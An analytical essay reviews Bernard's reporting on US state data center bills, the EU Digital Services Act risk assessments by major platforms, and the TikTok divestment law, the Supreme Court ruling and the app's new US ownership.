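Data centers are buildings full of servers that run AI and other online services. Many states offered tax breaks to attract them, then found that the centers strained the grid and could raise other customers' electricity bills. In August 2025, Bernard reviewed more than 300 bills from Congress and the state legislatures, covering the 2025 session and the one before it, in *Through 300+ Bills, US Lawmakers Juggle Data Center Priorities* (Bernard, 2025).

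This time he published definitions of his categories. "Incentive+" means that a bill creates or expands a benefit for data centers, and "Incentive-" that it removes a benefit or makes it harder to get. Other tags cover fees, regulation, the environment, studies, electricity capacity, and bills that stop local governments from singling out cryptocurrency mines. A bill can do several of these things, so the groups below overlap.

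| What the bills would do | Number | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|
| Increase incentives | 131 | Over 60% had at least one Democrat |
| Reduce incentives or tackle harms directly | 160 | Just over half had at least one Republican |
| Limit costs and strain on the grid | 59 | Over 60% had at least one Republican |
| Set up studies or collect data | 55 | No figure given |

Arkansas's HB1444, now law, is an Incentive+ bill because it extends a tax break to smaller data centers and more types of equipment. It also matches the definition of Incentive- because it requires larger facilities to invest more before they qualify and excludes cryptocurrency mining. Michigan made a similar bargain in 2024, extending the deadline for its tax break but requiring data centers to create more jobs, meet efficiency standards for electricity and water, and pay enough for power to cover any extra cost to other customers.

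Bernard concluded that Republicans were generally friendlier to data centers, but that the issue was less polarized than much of US politics. The sponsor figures support this conclusion only loosely. A bill with a single Democratic sponsor and no Republicans counts toward the 60% in the first row, so the figure shows that Democrats also backed incentives, but not how often the parties worked together.

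Water supplies, noise and damage to parks worried lawmakers in both parties, and a third of the bills with environmental protections had a Republican sponsor. Carbon emissions divided the parties more. A Minnesota bill that would have required data centers to use only carbon-free electricity by 2031 died in committee. Some bills would make utilities charge data centers a special rate that covers all the costs they cause. Others would delay approval until the grid had enough capacity.

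Lawmakers also lacked basic facts, partly because some developers had local governments sign nondisclosure agreements. An Oregon bill would have required data centers to report their water and electricity use and required the state to publish the figures. Bernard found it "heartening" that legislators were recognizing trade-offs and asking for research. But he wondered how much damage would be done before they found a balance, and how much industry influence would skew it.

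He gives the dates of his search but not the search terms, which makes the review hard to repeat. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Data Centers and Their Energy Use Trends in State Capitals* describes its method in more detail. The center's researchers searched a commercial database of state bills for phrases such as "data center" and "large load", discarded irrelevant results, and sorted the rest by topic and by whether they had passed. They then used ChatGPT and Gemini to look for bills they had missed, and checked the links.

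A year later, lawmakers were mostly trying to restrict data centers. Bernard (2026) found in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* that only about 54 of 473 bills in the 2026 legislatures, or 11%, dealt with new or larger incentives, down from about 98 of 308, or 32%, in his earlier set. Almost 90% tried to address or investigate the problems data centers cause. Lawmakers had enacted 47 measures by the end of July, none of them federal. Sixteen imposed new regulations, nine reduced incentives and only two increased them.

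The percentages are only roughly comparable. His first article counted 131 bills that increased incentives, which would be about 43% of 308, and the second doesn't explain why that number fell to 98. The two sets also seem to overlap, because some of the 2026 legislatures began work in early 2025. Neither problem undermines the main finding, since the fall to 11% is large whichever count is used.

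Bernard says in the article that he had been tracking the bills for the Halt the Harm Network, an environmental justice group. Readers therefore have reason to check his choice of categories, though other evidence supports his account. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *How The Data Center Backlash Is Growing In U.S. Statehouses* (2026) cites a Washington Post count of at least 375 state bills in just over half of 2026, more than in the previous three years combined.

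Bernard doubted that studies, modest rules and smaller tax breaks would do much to slow data center construction. He thought local action might have had more effect than state bills, but he did not include it in his count. *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), a client alert from the law firm McGuireWoods, reports that more than 100 local governments had banned or restricted data centers by August 2026, and that New York had become the first state to impose a moratorium statewide.

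## Reading platforms' risk reports and the TikTok case

Most of the bills in Bernard's surveys were proposals, so he could only describe what they would do. The DSA, the EU's law on online platforms, was already in force when he studied it closely in December 2024, so he could read what companies had written to comply with it.

### What the law requires

The DSA puts its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. Article 34 requires each of them to assess the systemic risks its service creates, under four headings:

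- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy and free expression
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security
- gender-based violence and harm to public health, minors, and physical and mental well-being

A company must also consider how its recommendation algorithms, moderation, terms of service, advertising and use of data affect these risks. Article 35 then requires the company to reduce the risks. An independent auditor checks the work, and the company publishes the risk report and the audit without confidential details. Sullivan (2025), in *Systemic Risk Assessments Hold Clues for EU Platform Enforcement*, counted 19 services in the first round of reports, in late November 2024.

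Most of the companies Bernard studied score each risk twice, once without any safeguards (inherent risk) and once with the company's safeguards in place (residual risk). Each score combines how severe the harm would be with how likely it is. Google admitted that its inherent scores were "theoretical, imprecise, and abstract", because it had long had safeguards and had to imagine its services without them.

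*DSA risk assessment reports* (2024), by the research project DSA Observatory, puts the risk reports from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X at about 90 pages each. It also asks whether the public versions omit material without saying so, and suggests that the European Commission could clarify this.

### The first five reports

Bernard read the reports over four days and published his notes as he went. These notes became *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms* (Bernard, 2024). The table compares his findings.

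| Report | How the company divided the risks | Scores it published | Auditor's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 19 "problem areas" containing 122 risks | Ratings for each problem area | Declined to judge most of it |
| Instagram | Same as Facebook | Ratings that differ from Facebook's in 3 areas | Declined to judge most of it |
| YouTube | 40 risks across all Google services | No table of scores | Compliant, with recommendations |
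| TikTok | Close to the law's own list | A priority tier for each risk | Declined to judge most of it |
| X | Close to the law's own list | All scores, with the scoring rules | Negative on two of three measures |

The auditor of Meta and TikTok declined because the Commission was already investigating both companies. That left YouTube as the only one of the five with a positive audit of its whole risk assessment, though its auditor, EY, wanted enough documentation to reproduce Google's scores.

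Instagram's report matched Facebook's almost word for word. Bernard objected that Instagram has a different age profile, more focus on creators and different privacy norms, so its risks should differ too. YouTube's report was the most satisfying to read, with real examples and discussion of trade-offs, but for many of the 40 risks it included almost nothing about how YouTube performed.

In plain tables, TikTok briefly explained how each risk could arise and what it might do to society, which Meta and Google mostly didn't do in their reports. TikTok also described checks built into its For You feed, the stream of recommended videos that most users watch. Some videos are allowed on the app but not in the feed, and a video that reaches a certain number of views goes to a human reviewer. The company had also simulated a live-streamed mass shooting to test its systems.

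X published the most complete scores and admitted that some risks remained high. It also expressed more concern than the others that too much moderation could do harm, for instance by driving suspended users to more obscure sites. X limits the reach of some posts instead of removing them, but it blacked out many figures, including those that would show whether this policy works.

The audit of X undermined the report's apparent candor. The auditor, FTI, found that X had not properly considered how its recommendation algorithm affects each risk, and that it measured its safeguards with little more than counts of valid user reports and mistaken removals. X also failed to provide some evidence FTI requested. Someone who read only the report would probably have ranked X near the top for openness, so Bernard concluded that the value of the exercise depends on reliable audits or investigations.

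In all five reports, Bernard had trouble telling which safeguards the assessment had prompted and which the company already had or was planning. He understood why companies withhold details, since a detailed account of how a service harms people invites scrutiny from regulators, lawsuits and bad press.

### How Meta defined its risks

Bernard's most serious criticism was of Meta. The company translated the law's broad headings into its 19 problem areas, most of which match one or a few of its existing Community Standards. He thought this was "putting its thumb on the scale", because a company that defines risks by its own rules will tend to find them already under control.

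Meta's treatment of suicide and self-injury in its report shows how the translation works. The law requires platforms to assess serious harm to a person's physical and mental well-being. Meta looks for users who post material that its rules on suicide and self-injury prohibit, and its safeguards are tools for finding and limiting that material. The weaknesses it admits are also about finding and limiting it. Meta wrote that legal restrictions stop it from using classifiers to look for this content in Facebook groups. On Instagram, it wanted to rank whole accounts focused on the subject lower in search results, as well as individual posts.

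If a teenager loses sleep to endless scrolling, or feels worse about their looks after using beauty filters, nobody has broken a rule, so Meta's method has no obvious place to count the harm. Bernard lists sleep disruption, excessive use, social comparison and beauty filters among the topics that Meta omitted or barely mentioned. A low residual score could therefore mean that Meta enforces its rules well, while giving regulators little information about how the app affects well-being.

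Meta assumed that risks can arise "when users share policy violating content or engage in policy violating behaviour", and that these violations may have wider effects. This makes some sense, since Meta's rules already cover many serious harms and it has staff and data for measuring violations. Meta also considered design. In discussing discriminatory content, it reported giving less weight to comments and shares when choosing posts to recommend. But it mostly discussed the ways design made users' misconduct worse.

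Bernard thought Meta's approach unsurprising because the Commission had given companies so little guidance. But Google had no more guidance than Meta, and almost half of the 40 risks it listed concerned the "design and functioning" of its services. X's report, which Bernard found careless in places, also raised the effect of infinite scrolling on minors' mental health. The lack of guidance therefore allowed Meta's approach but doesn't explain why Meta chose it.

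Reich and Calabrese (2025), writing for civil society groups, made similar criticisms of Meta's reports. *Five critical lessons from three years of DSA risk assessments*, by the European nonprofit law center ECNL, covers the same five platforms through 2025 and concludes that the assessments are unlikely to give outsiders meaningful insight into how platforms reduce risk. It recommends tying assessments to specific risks instead of making vague declarations. Bernard suggested that the Commission might write separate guidance for each platform, since there are few of them and they differ so much, but he recognized that companies might then complain of unfair treatment.

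### What changed in the 2025 reports

A year later Bernard compared the new reports with the old ones and added LinkedIn. He argued in *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA* (2025) that several companies had moved toward the Trump administration's positions, even in documents written for European officials. The evidence is mostly small changes in wording.

| Company | Hate speech | Information integrity | Diversity |
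|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | "Hate speech" became "hateful conduct"; the report defends looser rules | Disinformation lost its separate section | No more mention of the Civil Rights team or civil rights training |
| Google / YouTube | Removed as an example in a couple of places | "Misinformation" and "disinformation" became "misleading information" | "Promoting equity" became "Equality of access" |
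| LinkedIn | No mention that it had dropped its bans on misgendering and deadnaming | Health misinformation moved out of the main text | No change noted |
| TikTok | Gender identity added to a list of hate speech categories | More detail on fact-checking | New implicit bias training for staff |

Meta made countering disinformation part of its work against "coordinated inauthentic behavior", meaning networks of accounts that mislead people about who runs them. Meta can usually identify these networks by how the accounts behave, without deciding whether a claim is true. It added that society has no consensus on what misinformation is. Google cut the World Health Organization from a sentence about reliable medical sources and stopped mentioning its "prebunking" campaigns, which warn people about misleading claims in advance.

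Bernard cautioned that companies were still changing their methods and the structure of their reports, and that they may have cut text to save space or because it no longer applied. Meta, for example, had disbanded its Civil Rights team, so removing the team from its report doesn't show that Meta was using the report to send a political message.

Google's changes are harder to attribute to editing. Saving space doesn't require replacing "misinformation" throughout a report, and most of the changes Bernard found there point the same way. YouTube also didn't mention that it had removed gender identity from its hate speech policy. It deleted a quarter as many comments for hate speech in the first quarter of 2025 as in the second quarter of 2024, while removing slightly more videos. Weaker enforcement could explain the drop in deleted comments, but so could fewer hateful comments or a change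 in how YouTube classifies them.

The retreat on misinformation also began before Trump returned to office. Kraemer, Bernard and colleagues (2024) found in *A Guide to Social Media Moderation Policies for the Post-Election Period* that X, Facebook and YouTube had already narrowed their rules on election misinformation since the 2022 midterms, partly under pressure from a Republican-led House subcommittee. Of the four companies in the guide, only TikTok still had policies against most forms of election misinformation. Bernard is the second of six named authors, and the guide doesn't list their individual contributions.

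Fear of Washington doesn't easily explain TikTok's report. The company depended on Trump not enforcing a law against it, yet its report moved the other way. European pressure is a possible reason. The Commission was investigating TikTok over Russian interference in Romania's 2024 presidential election, and the company described its election work there at length. But Meta was under investigation in Europe too, so that pressure can't fully explain the difference. X's report changed little, perhaps because the company had adopted its positions on speech well before 2025.

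The Civil Liberties Union for Europe and the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD) compared the same two rounds and emphasized how little had changed. Arning writes in *Latest DSA Risk Assessment Reports Are 'Copy & Paste'* that their joint study found no relevant progress, and EPD's *The Digital Services Act* reports "no meaningful evolution" in how companies describe and address threats to civic discourse and elections. The two readings are compatible, because a company can change its vocabulary without improving its analysis, and the civil society groups were looking for improvement.

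Bernard also found surprisingly little new material on the risks of generative AI, except from Google. Companies had added more on subjects the Commission had stressed, especially risks to minors. The trade publication PYMNTS reported this point from his review.

### Enforcement since the first reports

Bernard expected EU regulators to notice the new wording, and he had some reason to. The Commission cited TikTok's 2023 and 2024 risk assessments when it announced its investigation of the company over the Romanian election. In late 2025 it issued its first DSA fine against a very large platform, X, while TikTok avoided a similar penalty by cooperating and making binding commitments.

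The Commission has also made a preliminary finding that TikTok's design contributes to addictive use and may break the law. According to the Open Markets Institute's *European Commission's Preliminary Finding Against TikTok Is a Landmark Moment*, the company would have to disable features such as infinite scroll. The finding isn't final, but it concerns harm to well-being from the app's design rather than from users' posts, a kind of risk that Bernard had found almost entirely absent from TikTok's first report.

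### The Supreme Court and Chinese manipulation

While the EU pressed TikTok to change how its app works, the US Congress objected to its owner, the Chinese company ByteDance. In April 2024, Congress passed a law giving ByteDance until January 19, 2025 to sell the app. If it didn't, app stores and other service providers would have to drop TikTok or face steep fines. TikTok, ByteDance and a group of creators sued, arguing that the law violated their free speech rights.

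Howe's *TikTok, Biden, Trump present arguments over app ban to justices* reports that the government defended the law by telling the Supreme Court that China could use the data TikTok collects on tens of millions of Americans for espionage or blackmail, and that it could covertly manipulate the platform to serve its own interests. At oral argument, Solicitor General Elizabeth Prelogar said that China has no First Amendment right to manipulate content in the United States, according to Scientific American's *U.S. TikTok Ban Looms as Supreme Court Hears Arguments*. TikTok's lawyer compared the app's algorithm to an editor's choices.

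A federal appeals court had already accepted the manipulation argument. In a passage quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Protecting Speech Against Governments* (2024), the majority reasoned that the First Amendment would bar the US government from controlling a platform in a comparable way, so China's ability to do so threatened free speech. But Communications of the ACM's *The TikTok Ban and Its Consequences* points out that Americans have a right to receive foreign propaganda if they want it. Some members of Congress had also complained about pro-Palestinian videos on TikTok, which made it look as though they objected to the views on the platform as well as to its owner.

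Bernard's guide to the case appeared on January 9, 2025, the day before the oral argument. He drew the main questions from both sides' briefs, and Tech Policy Press suggested that the justices' handling of these questions might indicate how they would rule. CBS News (2025) reported that several justices worried about data collection at the hearing, while some seemed less persuaded by the manipulation claim.

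The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law on January 17 in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*. The decision depended on how strict a test the Court applied. A law that targets speech for its content must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass that test. A content-neutral law faces intermediate scrutiny, which means it must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and burden speech no more than is reasonably needed. The Court treated the law as content-neutral and relied on the government's interest in protecting Americans' data.

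In *What the Supreme Court Got Right in the TikTok Decision* (Tech Policy Press, 2025), Bernard thought the Court was wise not to engage with the claim that China could use TikTok to manipulate US politics. He cited Jeffrey Fisher, the creators' lawyer, who had told the Court that "mere ideas do not constitute a national security threat". He wrote "I don't think that's how any of this works" about Congress's theory of TikTok and misinformation when he introduced the article on Bluesky.

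His doubt about how manipulation would work needs some qualification. In his notes on TikTok's risk report a month earlier, he had written that a video kept out of the For You feed is unlikely to reach many users. Whoever controls the feed could therefore quietly bury or promote a subject, and this part of the government's fear is plausible. His skepticism is more convincing on whether doing so would change many people's politics.

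Fisher's legal point is stronger. If the Court had endorsed the manipulation argument, later governments could have cited the ruling to restrict other foreign-owned media for the views they carry. The conservative news site The Daily Signal noted that Justice Neil Gorsuch also praised the Court for not endorsing the argument.

However, an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argues that the Court had to consider Congress's purpose, because the motive behind a neutral-looking law may call for the stricter test. The Court could uphold the law under the easier test because it avoided the manipulation claim. Sharp's *Judicial Underreach* (2026) also argues that the ruling was too narrow. By staying silent, the Court kept a dangerous argument out of its precedents, but the government also did not have to defend that argument under the stricter test, where it was most likely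 to fail.

### The sale and the new owners

TikTok became unavailable in the United States on January 18, 2025 and came back about 14 hours later, after Trump promised not to penalize the companies that kept it running. Bernard (2025) tracked events from the law's passage in *A TikTok Ban Timeline* and updated the article until January 2026. The law allowed one 90-day extension, but Trump delayed enforcement on January 20, April 4 and June 19. The sale became part of trade talks with China, and China reportedly stalled a deal in April over new US tariffs.

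By December 2025 a group of investors that included Oracle looked likely to take over TikTok's US business. Some of the investors had links to Trump, and Bernard saw the administration's pressure on news organizations as a reason to ask what the new owners would do with the app. In *Who Will Own TikTok in the US and Why it Matters*, Bernard (2025) drew on a paper by Paddy Leerssen, a platform governance scholar at the University of Amsterdam, to answer this.

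Leerssen's paper describes three influences on a platform's content policy. Where one person is in control, as Elon Musk is at X, the owner's preferences can decide the policy. Where investors want a return, profit matters more, which favors cheap moderation and content that advertisers will accept. Trust and safety staff have their own professional standards and may keep some independence, partly because the systems they run are so complicated.

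Bernard applied this to the TikTok ownership shares reported in September 2025. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX would hold 45% between them, ByteDance 19.9% and other investors about 35%. No individual would have control. Oracle's executive chair, Larry Ellison, is a Trump ally and owns 41% of Oracle, but Oracle was reportedly buying as a corporation. Bernard therefore thought commercial motives might dominate, especially since TikTok needs to look safe for its young users. But he warned that leaders' politics could tip a decision when politics and profit favored the same choice, and he thought it was far too early to draw a conclusion.

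His article on the risk reports, published the next day, gives a reason to take that warning seriously. LinkedIn dropped its protections for trans users in 2025, even though it belongs to Microsoft, which Leerssen places at the opposite end of the scale from X because Microsoft's largest shareholders are institutions. If a company like that changes its policies with the political climate, spreading TikTok's shares among many investors won't do much to protect its content policy from the White House.

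The deal closed in January 2026. *Shareholder Control and the New Politics of Platform Regulation* (Leerssen, 2026) dates TikTok's agreement to January 20, and Bernard writes that the company announced a new joint venture on January 22. The venture is responsible for US data protection, the security of the algorithm, and trust and safety. Its chief executive, Adam Presser, previously managed TikTok's operations and trust and safety. The seven-member board includes TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, and representatives of Oracle, Silver Lake, MGX and the trading firm Susquehanna. Bernard called the result a "qualified divestment", which is more exact than Leerssen's "sale" to American investors because ByteDance was expected to hold a stake and MGX is based in Abu Dhabi.

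Critics of the ruling think it replaced one danger with another. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The US Supreme Court's TikTok Ruling Is a Scandal* argues that the ruling's main effect has been to give the US government enormous power over a platform that tens of millions of Americans use every day. A later article in Lawfare cites evidence that, since the change of ownership, TikTok has blocked posts critical of Trump's immigration policies or related to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Blocked posts alone don't show that an owner or an official ordered the blocking, since moderation systems also make mistakes. Researchers would need TikTok's internal records to find out, or enough data on its feed to compare how it treats posts from different political sides.
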